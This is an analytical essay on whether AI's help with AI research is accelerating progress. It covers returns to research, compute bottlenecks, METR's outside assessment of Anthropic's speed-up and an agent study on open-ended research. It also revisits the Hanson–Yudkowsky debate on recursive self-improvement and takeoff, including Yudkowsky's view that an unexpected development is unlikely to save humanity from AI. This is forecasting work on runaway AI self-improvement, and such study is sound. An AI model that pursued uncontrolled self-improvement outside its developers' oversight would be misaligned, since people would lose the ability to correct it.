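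Factory owners gained much more from electricity when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and put up lighter, single-floor buildings. This meant replacing factories that still worked, so most owners waited until the old ones wore out. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, yet in about 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920.

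Philippon dates one of his three increases in productivity growth to about 1930, nearly fifty years after those power stations opened. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, connects that increase with the electrification of factories. The link is plausible but unproven, because a statistical test can find the date when growth changed but not the reason. The other two increases are harder to explain. Railways may account for the one in 1830, but the one in 1650 has no obvious cause.

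Electrification helped its own spread to some extent. Electrified factories made motors, cables and generators more cheaply, which led more owners to switch. But each round took years because it involved new buildings and new working habits. The speed-up was in output per worker, and it came long after the motor had become practical.

The delay is a problem for Christiano's four-year test and for anyone who dismisses a technology because productivity hasn't risen. Factory output in 1900 gave little hint of what the electric motor could do. If AI spreads through the economy in the same way, its abilities could grow a great deal before world output changed, and a fast rise in abilities inside one AI company might not show up in the output figures at all.

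## Whether AI's help with AI research is speeding up progress

A fast rise in ability inside an AI company may not show up in world output, so researchers have tried to measure the feedback loop directly, by estimating how much an improvement in AI adds to the research effort and how much further improvement that effort brings. Until recently they had to work mostly from historical growth rates. In 2026 AI companies published figures on how much of their research AI does, and in November an outside group reported on the pace of progress inside one of them.

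### Returns to research

Developers improve AI software by finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call this algorithmic efficiency in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). For example, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

Returns to research are the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose people have put in 100 years of work, and AI running on a fixed stock of computers then takes over the research. Each doubling of efficiency lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

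| Returns to research | Work for the first doubling | Work for the second doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 years | 59 years | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 100 years | 200 years | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| ½ | 300 years | 1,200 years | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

When returns are 1, the second doubling needs twice as much work as the first, but twice as many AI researchers do it, so it takes just as long. When returns are ½, the second doubling needs four times as much work and takes twice as long. When returns are 2, the work grows more slowly than the number of AI researchers, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the growth equation, k = 2 − 1/r, where r is the returns, so returns of 1 give k = 1, which is exponential growth.

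The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research productivity had been falling in many industries. Keeping up with Moore's law, for instance, took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This counts against Yudkowsky's assumption that a fixed number of human brains would produce exponential progress. But returns were still above 1, at around 5, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over those four decades while the number of researchers doubled about four times. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, progress can accelerate even while each gain takes more work, if the capacity to do the work grows fast enough.

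The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect allow a rough estimate of the returns to research effort in AI software. The staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff and chips are weighted accordingly, research effort roughly tripled each year. The returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, but estimates of efficiency differ widely.

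| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, another estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages, a higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

These values fall on both sides of 1. The measure of effort is also weak, because staff numbers include people who do no research and companies don't publish how much computing power their AI researchers use.

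Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published several papers on the question in 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that returns to research could well be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI did all the research. A follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden used values for these returns from 0.4 to 3.6, a range that allows for anything from a rapid fade in progress to an explosion.

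### Whether scarce computing power limits the loop

The threshold of 1 assumes that twice as many AI researchers means twice as much research effort. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models, and most of the rest for experiments.

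If thinking and experiments matter equally, and the amount of experimentation stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 41%. Returns must then be above 2 for progress to accelerate. However, more efficient algorithms also let many experiments run with less computing power. If doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many useful experiments on the same computers, the threshold goes back to 1. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether small experiments are good enough or researchers have to keep testing ideas on models near the size of the largest.

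Critics of the Forethought papers think large-scale experiments are essential, because a method that helps a small model may fail in a big one. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replied that AI systems doing research could choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. He also argued that algorithmic progress had not slowed, even though companies could run fewer full-scale experiments as training runs grew.

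Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a version of the formula Hanson used to combine farming and industry:

effort = (½Lᵃ + ½Eᵃ)^(1/a)

Here L is the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimentation. When a is close to 0, extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. The more negative a is, the sooner a shortage of experiments limits research. The table shows how much faster research becomes if E stays fixed.

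| Value of a | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With tenfold thinking, the first two rows are hard to tell apart, although only one has a limit. Past data come from companies whose researchers thought at human speed, so they provide little evidence about the right-hand columns. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers and computing power could replace each other at leading AI companies in 2025. One version of their model implied that the two could replace each other easily, and another that they hardly could. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

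### Share of work, speed on one task and overall pace

Anthropic has published figures about its own research that seem to conflict. In September 2026, it reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. On one test, Claude made training code run about 52 times faster. Yet in a system card (a safety report on a new model) published the same month, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic reported all of these results itself, and it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

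The figures can all be true because they measure different things. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 20 spent improving code and 80 spent choosing ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. An AI that does the coding 50 times faster cuts that step to 0.4 days. The project then takes 80.4 days, which is only 1.24 times as fast, because the rest of the work limits the gain, as it did with Engelbart's tools.

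The 52-fold figure is even further from the overall pace, because it measures how much faster the code ran, not how much faster anyone worked. A test can start from slow code, whereas a company has usually already improved the code it depends on. If that code uses half of a chip's capacity, it can be made at most twice as fast on that chip.

The share of work that AI leads can overstate or understate how much AI speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the company would be 1.35 times as fast. If Claude took as long as people had, and everyone waited for it, the company would be no faster. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, which could raise the pace well beyond 1.35 times without changing the share.

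Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more code, the people who check the code became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They studied test results for released and unreleased models and data on staffing and computing power, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

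The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about two years of progress in one. This gain is far smaller than the jumps of a century or more in AI Impacts' study, but a lasting change of pace would matter more to Yudkowsky's argument than a single jump.

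METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. On these figures, AI's help makes progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be, rather than twice as fast.

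Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had been rising. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

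Anthropic was also less certain in private than in public. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires that the pace double and that it can plausibly attribute the doubling to AI.

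METR's estimate has several weaknesses. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their real ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had.

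The estimate also relies on the Epoch index, whose spacing is arbitrary and which is biased towards tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR thought that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But it had also seen signs that some growth rates had risen further, and that the index sometimes understated gains in practical use.

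Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The case for continuing acceleration therefore depends heavily on three unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

Outsiders can't check most of the other evidence either, because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removal by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a separate analysis from Anthropic. METR took no payment for the work and its researchers saw the full evidence, so their judgement counts for more than a company's claim about itself,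 but nobody else can reproduce their result.

### How much faster the researchers are working

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers' own work by much more, argues Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms normally supply half of the progress, they must advance three times as fast to double the total, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If they supply two-thirds, they must advance two and a half times as fast.

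Better algorithms in turn require both thinking and experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so for algorithms to advance two to three times as fast, thinking must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to roughly ten times because a faster company has already used up the easy ideas. On this estimate, each researcher does about ten days' work in a day, which differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate with one another.

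Anthropic's staff give a similar figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The agreement adds little support. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a speedup for one person doesn't mean an equal speedup for the company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People also judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date,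 but people may still misjudge how much newer ones speed them up.

Cotra's estimate assumes that thinking can make up for missing experiments. If a were −1 in the formula above, no amount of extra thinking could make algorithms advance more than twice as fast, so thinking alone couldn't have produced the acceleration she infers. If a were −0.2, thinking would have to speed up 7.7 times, instead of 6.3, to make algorithms advance two and a half times as fast. METR's result is therefore some evidence against the strictest limit on the loop, unless Anthropic also found ways to run more or better experiments. It can't rule out a limit that would matter only after much larger speed-ups.

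### Research without an automatic check

People at Anthropic told METR that AI had sped up research mostly by assisting them, and that the work it did on its own had mattered less so far. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI does a whole project. Kapoor and Narayanan, who described AI as a normal technology, both worked on the study.

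Most tests of AI research measure how well a system can improve one score, such as the speed of a program. In an open-ended project, researchers must also choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question and notice when an approach has failed. Other developers have submitted AI-written papers to academic conferences, and a few were accepted. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that are accepted.

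Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, they gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 worth of access to AI models, computing power for experiments and full use of the internet. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't yet public. The original researchers then graded the results, having learned what a good answer required from months of work on the same questions.

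The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions similar to those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that people later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

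A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own methods. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The result is consistent with a doubled pace at Anthropic, where people can choose the direction and leave the engineering to AI. It suggests that human judgement was still a bottleneck in mid-2026, and that removing people would have slowed the process.

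The writer Ramez Naam was similarly sceptical about OpenAI in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He read the company's own data as showing no clear improvement on real research tasks, even though scores on many other tests had kept rising. If he is right, those scores overstate what newer models add to research.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Progress can speed up without being able to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They test for this by multiplying three quantities: the returns to research, the amount by which more capable AI raises research effort, and the amount by which better algorithms raise capability. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

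Using the Epoch index, the researchers estimate that each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. For example, if returns to research are 1, research productivity must double each time efficiency doubles. If doubling efficiency adds five points, five increases of 15% multiply to about 2, which is just enough. The researchers estimate that the actual gain since AI coding agents arrived is about 9% a point. Five increases of 9% multiply to only 1.54, which is less than the doubling required.

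By this calculation, the loop was not yet strong enough to cross the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, partly because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. They also think the gain per point has been increasing, so the loop could cross the threshold soon.

A loop below the threshold can still double the pace of progress. If new staff and computers bring a company ten improvements a year, and every two improvements lead to one more, those ten eventually become twenty. Progress is then twice as fast as without the loop, but it doesn't keep accelerating, and it would gradually slow if the company stopped expanding. METR's estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues are therefore compatible. One year at double speed isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic has moved to a new steady pace or will keep accelerating.

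Cotra and Mowshowitz both point out that simply projecting the recent trend leads to superintelligence or fully automated AI research within about a year. That projection requires each gain to keep strengthening the feedback loop. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and was not confident in this conclusion.

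The loop might also strengthen for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them 50 times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls from 2 units to 1.02. This nearly doubles overall efficiency, but further work on the same process can add almost nothing until someone improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts of progress because AI is likely to help most where checking its results takes few resources.

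Revenue could sustain the feedback loop even when better algorithms alone can't. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to train better models. This route is slower, since companies have to buy chips and build data centres, but it doesn't assume that computing power stays fixed. Algorithmic progress has depended on growth in computing power, so it could also slow if limits on electricity or investment held back that growth.

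Even a self-sustaining acceleration might cover only some abilities. AI could become much better at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, where it can check its answers, while improving more slowly at work that depends on scarce data or slow feedback. This gap would be likely in Burnham's contingent world, where developers have to build each skill separately. The index METR used could then show a strong acceleration even if the pace of progress in other kinds of work barely changed.

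## When an abstraction can be trusted in a new case

Nobody has yet seen an AI take over all the work of improving itself, so the measurements from 2026 can't show directly what would happen if one did. Any forecast has to rely on an abstraction drawn from other cases. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2008 debate arguing about which abstractions can be trusted in a new case, and Ngo and Yudkowsky took up the question again in 2021. In 2023 a LessWrong user checked whose predictions from the 2008 debate had turned out better.

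### Hanson's rule

Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had grouped AI with farming and industry because of a superficial resemblance. Hanson objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* that he had interpreted the pattern in terms of deeper causes. He answered more fully in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, arguing that no feature is deep or superficial in itself, only more or less useful for a given purpose.

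Hanson thought economists already had suitable concepts for machine intelligence. As he understood Yudkowsky's scenario, a largely self-contained system suddenly grows faster because of a new kind of feedback, and its capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. Economists had long studied such growth in real economies.

He made this a rule in *Test Near, Apply Far*, a post of 3 December 2008. As MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far* summarises it, people should avoid inventing abstractions that deal only with distant things, and should make sure the ones they use are useful for familiar things. An idea that applies only to superintelligent machines can't be checked until such machines exist, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed for decades.

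Hanson later called this his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. In *Vet Abstractions*, he warned people not to trust an abstraction just because they understand it and can write fluently with it. He recommended testing abstract claims on examples, or starting with patterns in the examples and seeing which abstractions fit.

The rule protects well against ideas made up to suit the occasion. But a concept can pass thousands of tests and still fail when something that was the same in all of them changes. For example, every economy that economists have studied depended on human brains, so concepts tested on those economies might fail in one that doesn't.

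### Where groupings come from

Yudkowsky replied to the hammer post the next day with *Whence Your Abstractions?*. Hanson had written that how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but would be very annoying to pack. People see this immediately because they imagine trying to fit the pin into the kit. Yudkowsky concluded that people choose the relevant features by thinking about causes, and that Hanson must have made some causal judgement when he grouped AI with farming. He wanted Hanson to defend that judgement openly.

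He illustrated the difference with the death of Socrates. Someone who has seen other people die after drinking hemlock can predict that Socrates will die too. Someone who knows that coniine, a poison in hemlock, stops nerves from controlling muscles can predict his death without having seen a previous case.

A commenter thought this comparison was unfair because it set a five-year-old's reasoning against a graduate's. Another reader observed that "optimisation process" was as broad a category as any of Hanson's. The chemist also relies on categories, because she assumes that Socrates's nerves work like other people's and that one molecule of coniine behaves like another. She can trust those assumptions because chemists and doctors have tested them many times. Her causal reasoning therefore satisfies Hanson's rule, even though she has never seen anyone drink hemlock.

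Causal reasoning can cover something entirely new if it consists of familiar parts in a new arrangement. Yudkowsky came close to saying this in a comment included in the book of his debate with Hanson. He said that nobody could have predicted the properties of the first living things from earlier events, because nothing like them had happened. But someone who modelled the atoms could have, because the atoms went on behaving as they always had.

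The parts of a self-improving AI are much less familiar than atoms. In 2008 nobody had measured how much one improvement to an AI helps to find the next. Researchers have since estimated the returns to research, but their estimates fall on both sides of the value that separates accelerating from slowing progress.

The two men also disagreed about how different a new case can be before a record of past cases no longer helps predict it. Forecasters call a prediction from such a record the "outside view", and one from a case's inner workings the "inside view". In Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, one character says that anyone who has watched many people sleep can expect the next person to sleep for about eight hours, but should be less confident using the same record to predict a cat's sleep, and even less confident using it to draw conclusions about life and death. Plato, the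 other character, objects that the manager of any software project could then claim it was as different from other projects as a cat is from a person, and the first character replies that such managers are fools.

That answer doesn't help anyone tell a real difference from an excuse. Medical researchers approach the problem more usefully, as one of extrapolation. Reiss (2017) quotes the philosopher Daniel Steel, who defines extrapolation as using knowledge of a causal relationship in one population to try to draw a reliable conclusion about it in another. Suppose a drug works in adults and doctors want to give it to children. The two groups differ in many ways, but most of the differences don't matter. Doctors need to know whether children absorb the drug, break it down and respond to it as adults do, and how large any difference in these steps is.

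The same approach would narrow the argument about AI from the general differences between farms, factories and AI companies to whether the steps from research to growth still work the same way when machines do the research. Some steps, such as building a data centre, may change little at first. But the minds doing the research would be completely different, and past growth rates contain no evidence about that change.

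### Two curves with the same past

In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, another post from the debate, Yudkowsky argued that several abstractions may fit the same history but give different predictions for a new case. If so, their fit to the past is no reason to prefer one over another.

Suppose we have twenty years of records for a quantity that grew from 100 to 150. One person thinks it grows by about 2% a year (k = 1 in the growth equation). Another thinks k = 2, so the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity does.

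| Year | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 120 |
| 20 | 150 | 150 |
| 40 | 225 | 300 |
| 50 | 276 | 600 |
| 59 | 331 | 6,000 |

For the first twenty years, the curves never differ by more than about 2%. If the records are accurate only to within 5%, both people can say the evidence supports them, even though one expects modest growth to continue and the other expects the quantity to become infinite in year 60. Similarly, two of Hanson's own models of world output fit the record almost equally well but give very different speeds for the next growth mode.

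A few more years of data would separate these curves, because the gap reaches 9% by year 30. But more data can't help when the disagreement is about a cause that has never varied. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers has always doubled the speed of progress. Progress might depend on the number of researchers or on how much thinking they do. Both explanations fit every past case, because human researchers all think at roughly the same speed. If the same number of AI researchers think ten times as fast, the first explanation implies no change and the second implies progress ten times as fast.

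Yudkowsky had this kind of change in mind when he compared Hanson's method to extending a law about compressed gas past the point where the gas becomes a black hole. The law may fit every gas anyone has measured, but it no longer holds under those conditions.

His objection also applies to his own claim that a self-improving AI would either stall or take off, because the growth equation allows steadier growth too. When several abstractions fit, a forecaster should divide their confidence among them until they have an independent reason to prefer one. Hanson remarked that people can describe almost anything as completely new or as another example of something familiar, depending on which features they emphasise. So calling self-improving AI unprecedented is no better an argument than calling it another industrial revolution.

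### A sound argument about the wrong subject

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed abstractions in 2021, AI had improved enormously without redesigning itself. Ngo thought recursive self-improvement was a very powerful abstraction, but he took this progress as a warning that even powerful abstractions become messier when applied to the real world.

Yudkowsky replied that a forecaster can learn very little from messiness without working out which way it will shift the outcome. Ngo said that it predictably shifts outcomes away from what the abstraction implies.

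Both of them had a point, because they were talking about different predictions. The usual formula for a falling object ignores the air. If we knew only that reality was more complicated than the formula, we would expect the formula to be less accurate, as Ngo says, but we wouldn't know whether the object would land earlier or later than the formula predicts. To predict that it will land later, we also need to know that air slows falling objects.

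Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was a complication that Yudkowsky had not allowed for. It made self-improvement less important to AI progress over the following decade, which supports Ngo's view. It also made AI more general sooner than Yudkowsky had argued in 2008. An unexpected complication can therefore make an abstraction less relevant without slowing progress.

Yudkowsky blamed his mistake on what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure. People like to imagine failing at the interesting part of a problem, but they usually fail at a boring point before it. For example, a company's founders may worry about how their app will serve a million users, then go out of business because they can't hire enough programmers to build it. Their ideas about serving a million users could still be correct.

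Similarly, he said he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his strongest answer to Hanson. He hadn't noticed that Hanson's objections might fail earlier, if developers could make rapid progress just by using thousands of chips. He thought he had paid too much attention to an audience that took Hanson seriously, and too little to how reality might differ from his beliefs in either direction.

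Ngo wondered whether the difference between a messy abstraction and a change of subject was mainly a matter of words. Yudkowsky said it wasn't, because someone who makes a wrong argument about the right subject has a different lesson to learn from someone who makes "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter". Ngo then pointed out that the original forecast also needed the premise that nothing else would break the abstraction or make it much less relevant, and that with this premise included, the argument was incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had since learned to state such premises explicitly.

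This concession was important because adding the missing premise can greatly reduce the confidence a forecast deserves. If someone is 80% sure that a sufficiently advanced self-improving AI would take off, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that nothing else will transform the world first, the argument supports a forecast of 40%.

Ngo added that anyone who had known in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming should have trusted the abstraction less. Yudkowsky asked why a surprise should affect that part of his view in particular. That is a fair question about any single belief, but a surprise from any source can upset a forecast that depends on one mechanism.

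Yudkowsky's defence preserves his claim about what a sufficiently advanced AI would do, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because he can describe any AI that fails to take off as not yet advanced enough. His 2008 posts did name results that would count against him, so the claim can be refuted in principle, but no AI has yet met the conditions for the test. The doubled pace of progress at Anthropic doesn't meet them, because people still direct the work.

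To make the claim properly testable, Yudkowsky would have to say in advance what counts as advanced enough. He might choose the point where AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. If progress was no faster than before over the next two years, he couldn't attribute that to an earlier failure, because the abstraction would have failed in the kind of case it was meant to describe.

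### What a deep theory should predict

Ngo also asked what successful predictions Yudkowsky's general theory of minds had made. The theory was expected utility, in which a mind weighs outcomes by how likely they are and how much it wants them, and Yudkowsky used it to predict how powerful AIs would behave. Ngo thought that a theory deep enough to support such strong claims should also have led to new discoveries about minds that people can already study.

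Yudkowsky answered that the predictions of a deep theory rarely look impressive, because people can usually make the same predictions from common sense. For example, evolutionary psychology implies that people will enjoy sex, which surprises nobody, although he thought no other theory of the mind specifically implied it. His own theory similarly implies that people will look for a way around a new regulation that stops them from making money.

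Ngo didn't find this reassuring. Very clever people have badly misjudged how well their theories fitted facts they already knew, and he thought making predictions that could turn out false was almost the only reliable protection. He gave probability theory as an example of a deep theory that had passed this test. It implies, for instance, that the sum of many independent random amounts tends to follow a bell curve, and people have used this successfully in many unexpected places. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard he could count every useful algorithm based on expected utility in his favour, which seemed to him too easy a way to win.

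A successful prediction supports a theory over a rival only if the theory gave it a higher probability than the rival did. If both gave an event a 99% chance, seeing it happen is no reason to prefer either. If the theory gave it 80% and the rival 10%, the event multiplies the theory's probability relative to the rival's by eight. In principle, this also works for facts that people already know, so Yudkowsky is right that an old fact can support a theory. But someone who knows the answer can easily adjust the reasoning until it comes out right, which is Ngo's worry. Even without that problem, the regulation example is weak, because almost any theory of human behaviour implies that people will look for loopholes.

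Yudkowsky thought he had no better evidence, because natural selection and human beings are the only two general optimisers anyone has observed. He said that refusing to reason from them would just mean relying on other theories without admitting it. Ngo thought that having so few cases made it worse that Yudkowsky's theory had predicted nothing new about either of them.

Yudkowsky compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and sets off, without the confidence a detailed map would give. Yet he also put the chance that some unexpected development would save humanity from AI at less than 10%, partly, he explained, because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of good luck. Even with that explanation, such a low figure requires more confidence than the forest comparison suggests.

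His argument was stronger when he asked why Ngo didn't apply the same standard to Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*. That essay had no list of successful predictions either, and much of it explained why human evolution was a poor guide to AI.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (LessWrong, 2023) tried to judge whose ideas had worked better. The writer used only the book of the debate, which covers 2008 to 2013, to avoid choosing convenient examples. The writer looked for predictions that later events had tested, mostly kept those the two men had repeated, and then asked which man's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. The writer acknowledged skimming parts of the book and possibly missing some predictions.

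| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, Lenat's hand-written store of knowledge, promising? | No | Yes | Clearly Yudkowsky |
| Would AI or brain emulations come first? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Could AIs easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs became more alike | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one AI help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
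| Did AI mainly need better algorithms or more computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and knowledge | Hanson |
| Would AI need what people had already learned? | Not much | Yes | Unclear |
| Would progress come from a few big insights or many small ones? | A few big ones | Many small ones | Unclear |

The scorer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but thought reasonable judgements ranged from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky's guess about computing power counted heavily against him. In 2008 he guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, although he called this a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it".

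Commenters disputed several of the verdicts. Christiano would have given Yudkowsky the question about sharing what AIs had learned, because developers mostly trained new systems without reusing anything from the old ones. He would have given Hanson the question about human knowledge, because the most useful systems relied so much on imitating people. With those two changes, each man wins three questions.

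The scorer had mentioned combining two networks by averaging their internal settings. One commenter objected that this works only if the networks share a starting point and early training, which most large language models don't. Another asked how much researchers in 2008 could have done with modern chips, compared with modern research papers. He thought the papers alone would have let them make a lot of progress, so algorithms might deserve more credit.

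Another complaint was that the scoring was too generous to Hanson because it overlooked how badly his view fitted deep learning. He had expected different skills to need a lot of custom engineering. He had also predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would arrive well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, but language models have learned from ordinary writing and do not need Cyc.

The results are thin evidence for Hanson's rule about using tested abstractions, though the scorer believed they supported it. The score was three to two, the closest that five questions allow, and two of Hanson's three wins happened because AI designs became more alike. Those two predictions did come from his knowledge of how technologies and industries develop. But he based his view of computing power partly on what older AI researchers believed, and his enthusiasm for Cyc came from Lenat's experience with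 EURISKO, so neither tests growth economics.

The disagreement over the verdicts is itself a problem. One commenter compared it to astrology, in which people write things that readers will later interpret as correct. If both sides still argue about a prediction after its time is up, the prediction may have been too vague to test.

### The same questions in 2026

Yudkowsky's two clear wins have held up. The leading AI systems are still neural networks, nobody has emulated a human brain, and Cyc has had no visible part in recent progress.

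The evidence for Hanson's most successful prediction, that companies could use each other's methods, is now more mixed. Rivals still catch up with leading models within months. Anthropic also cut evidence from METR's report because it might help others go faster, which makes sense only if other companies could use the same methods. But secrecy may keep improvements inside one project for a while. Yudkowsky predicted this outcome, though his reason for expecting it was wrong.

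The question about computing power is more evenly balanced than it looked in 2023. By some recent estimates, better methods now contribute more to AI progress each year than the growth in chips does. But researchers find many of those methods by running experiments that need a lot of computing power. No one has come close to building a human-level mind that runs on a 1996 desktop. That doesn't prove such a program is impossible, so we still can't score the guess that it is possible.

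The role of human knowledge also remains hard to judge. Language models still learn first from human writing, as Hanson would expect. But in mathematics and programming, developers can also train them on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the models depend less on copying people in those fields, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

### Conditions both sides could accept

Hanson doesn't object to new abstractions once people have tested them. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would be very confident only in a detailed theory that had made detailed, correct predictions in advance. They could therefore agree on several conditions for trusting an abstraction in a new case:

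- Its supporters say which cause the old cases share with the new one, and why that cause matters.
- They have used it to predict something in a familiar case that rival ideas got wrong, and they wrote the prediction down first.
- They identify each step that will work differently in the new case, and have separate evidence about it.
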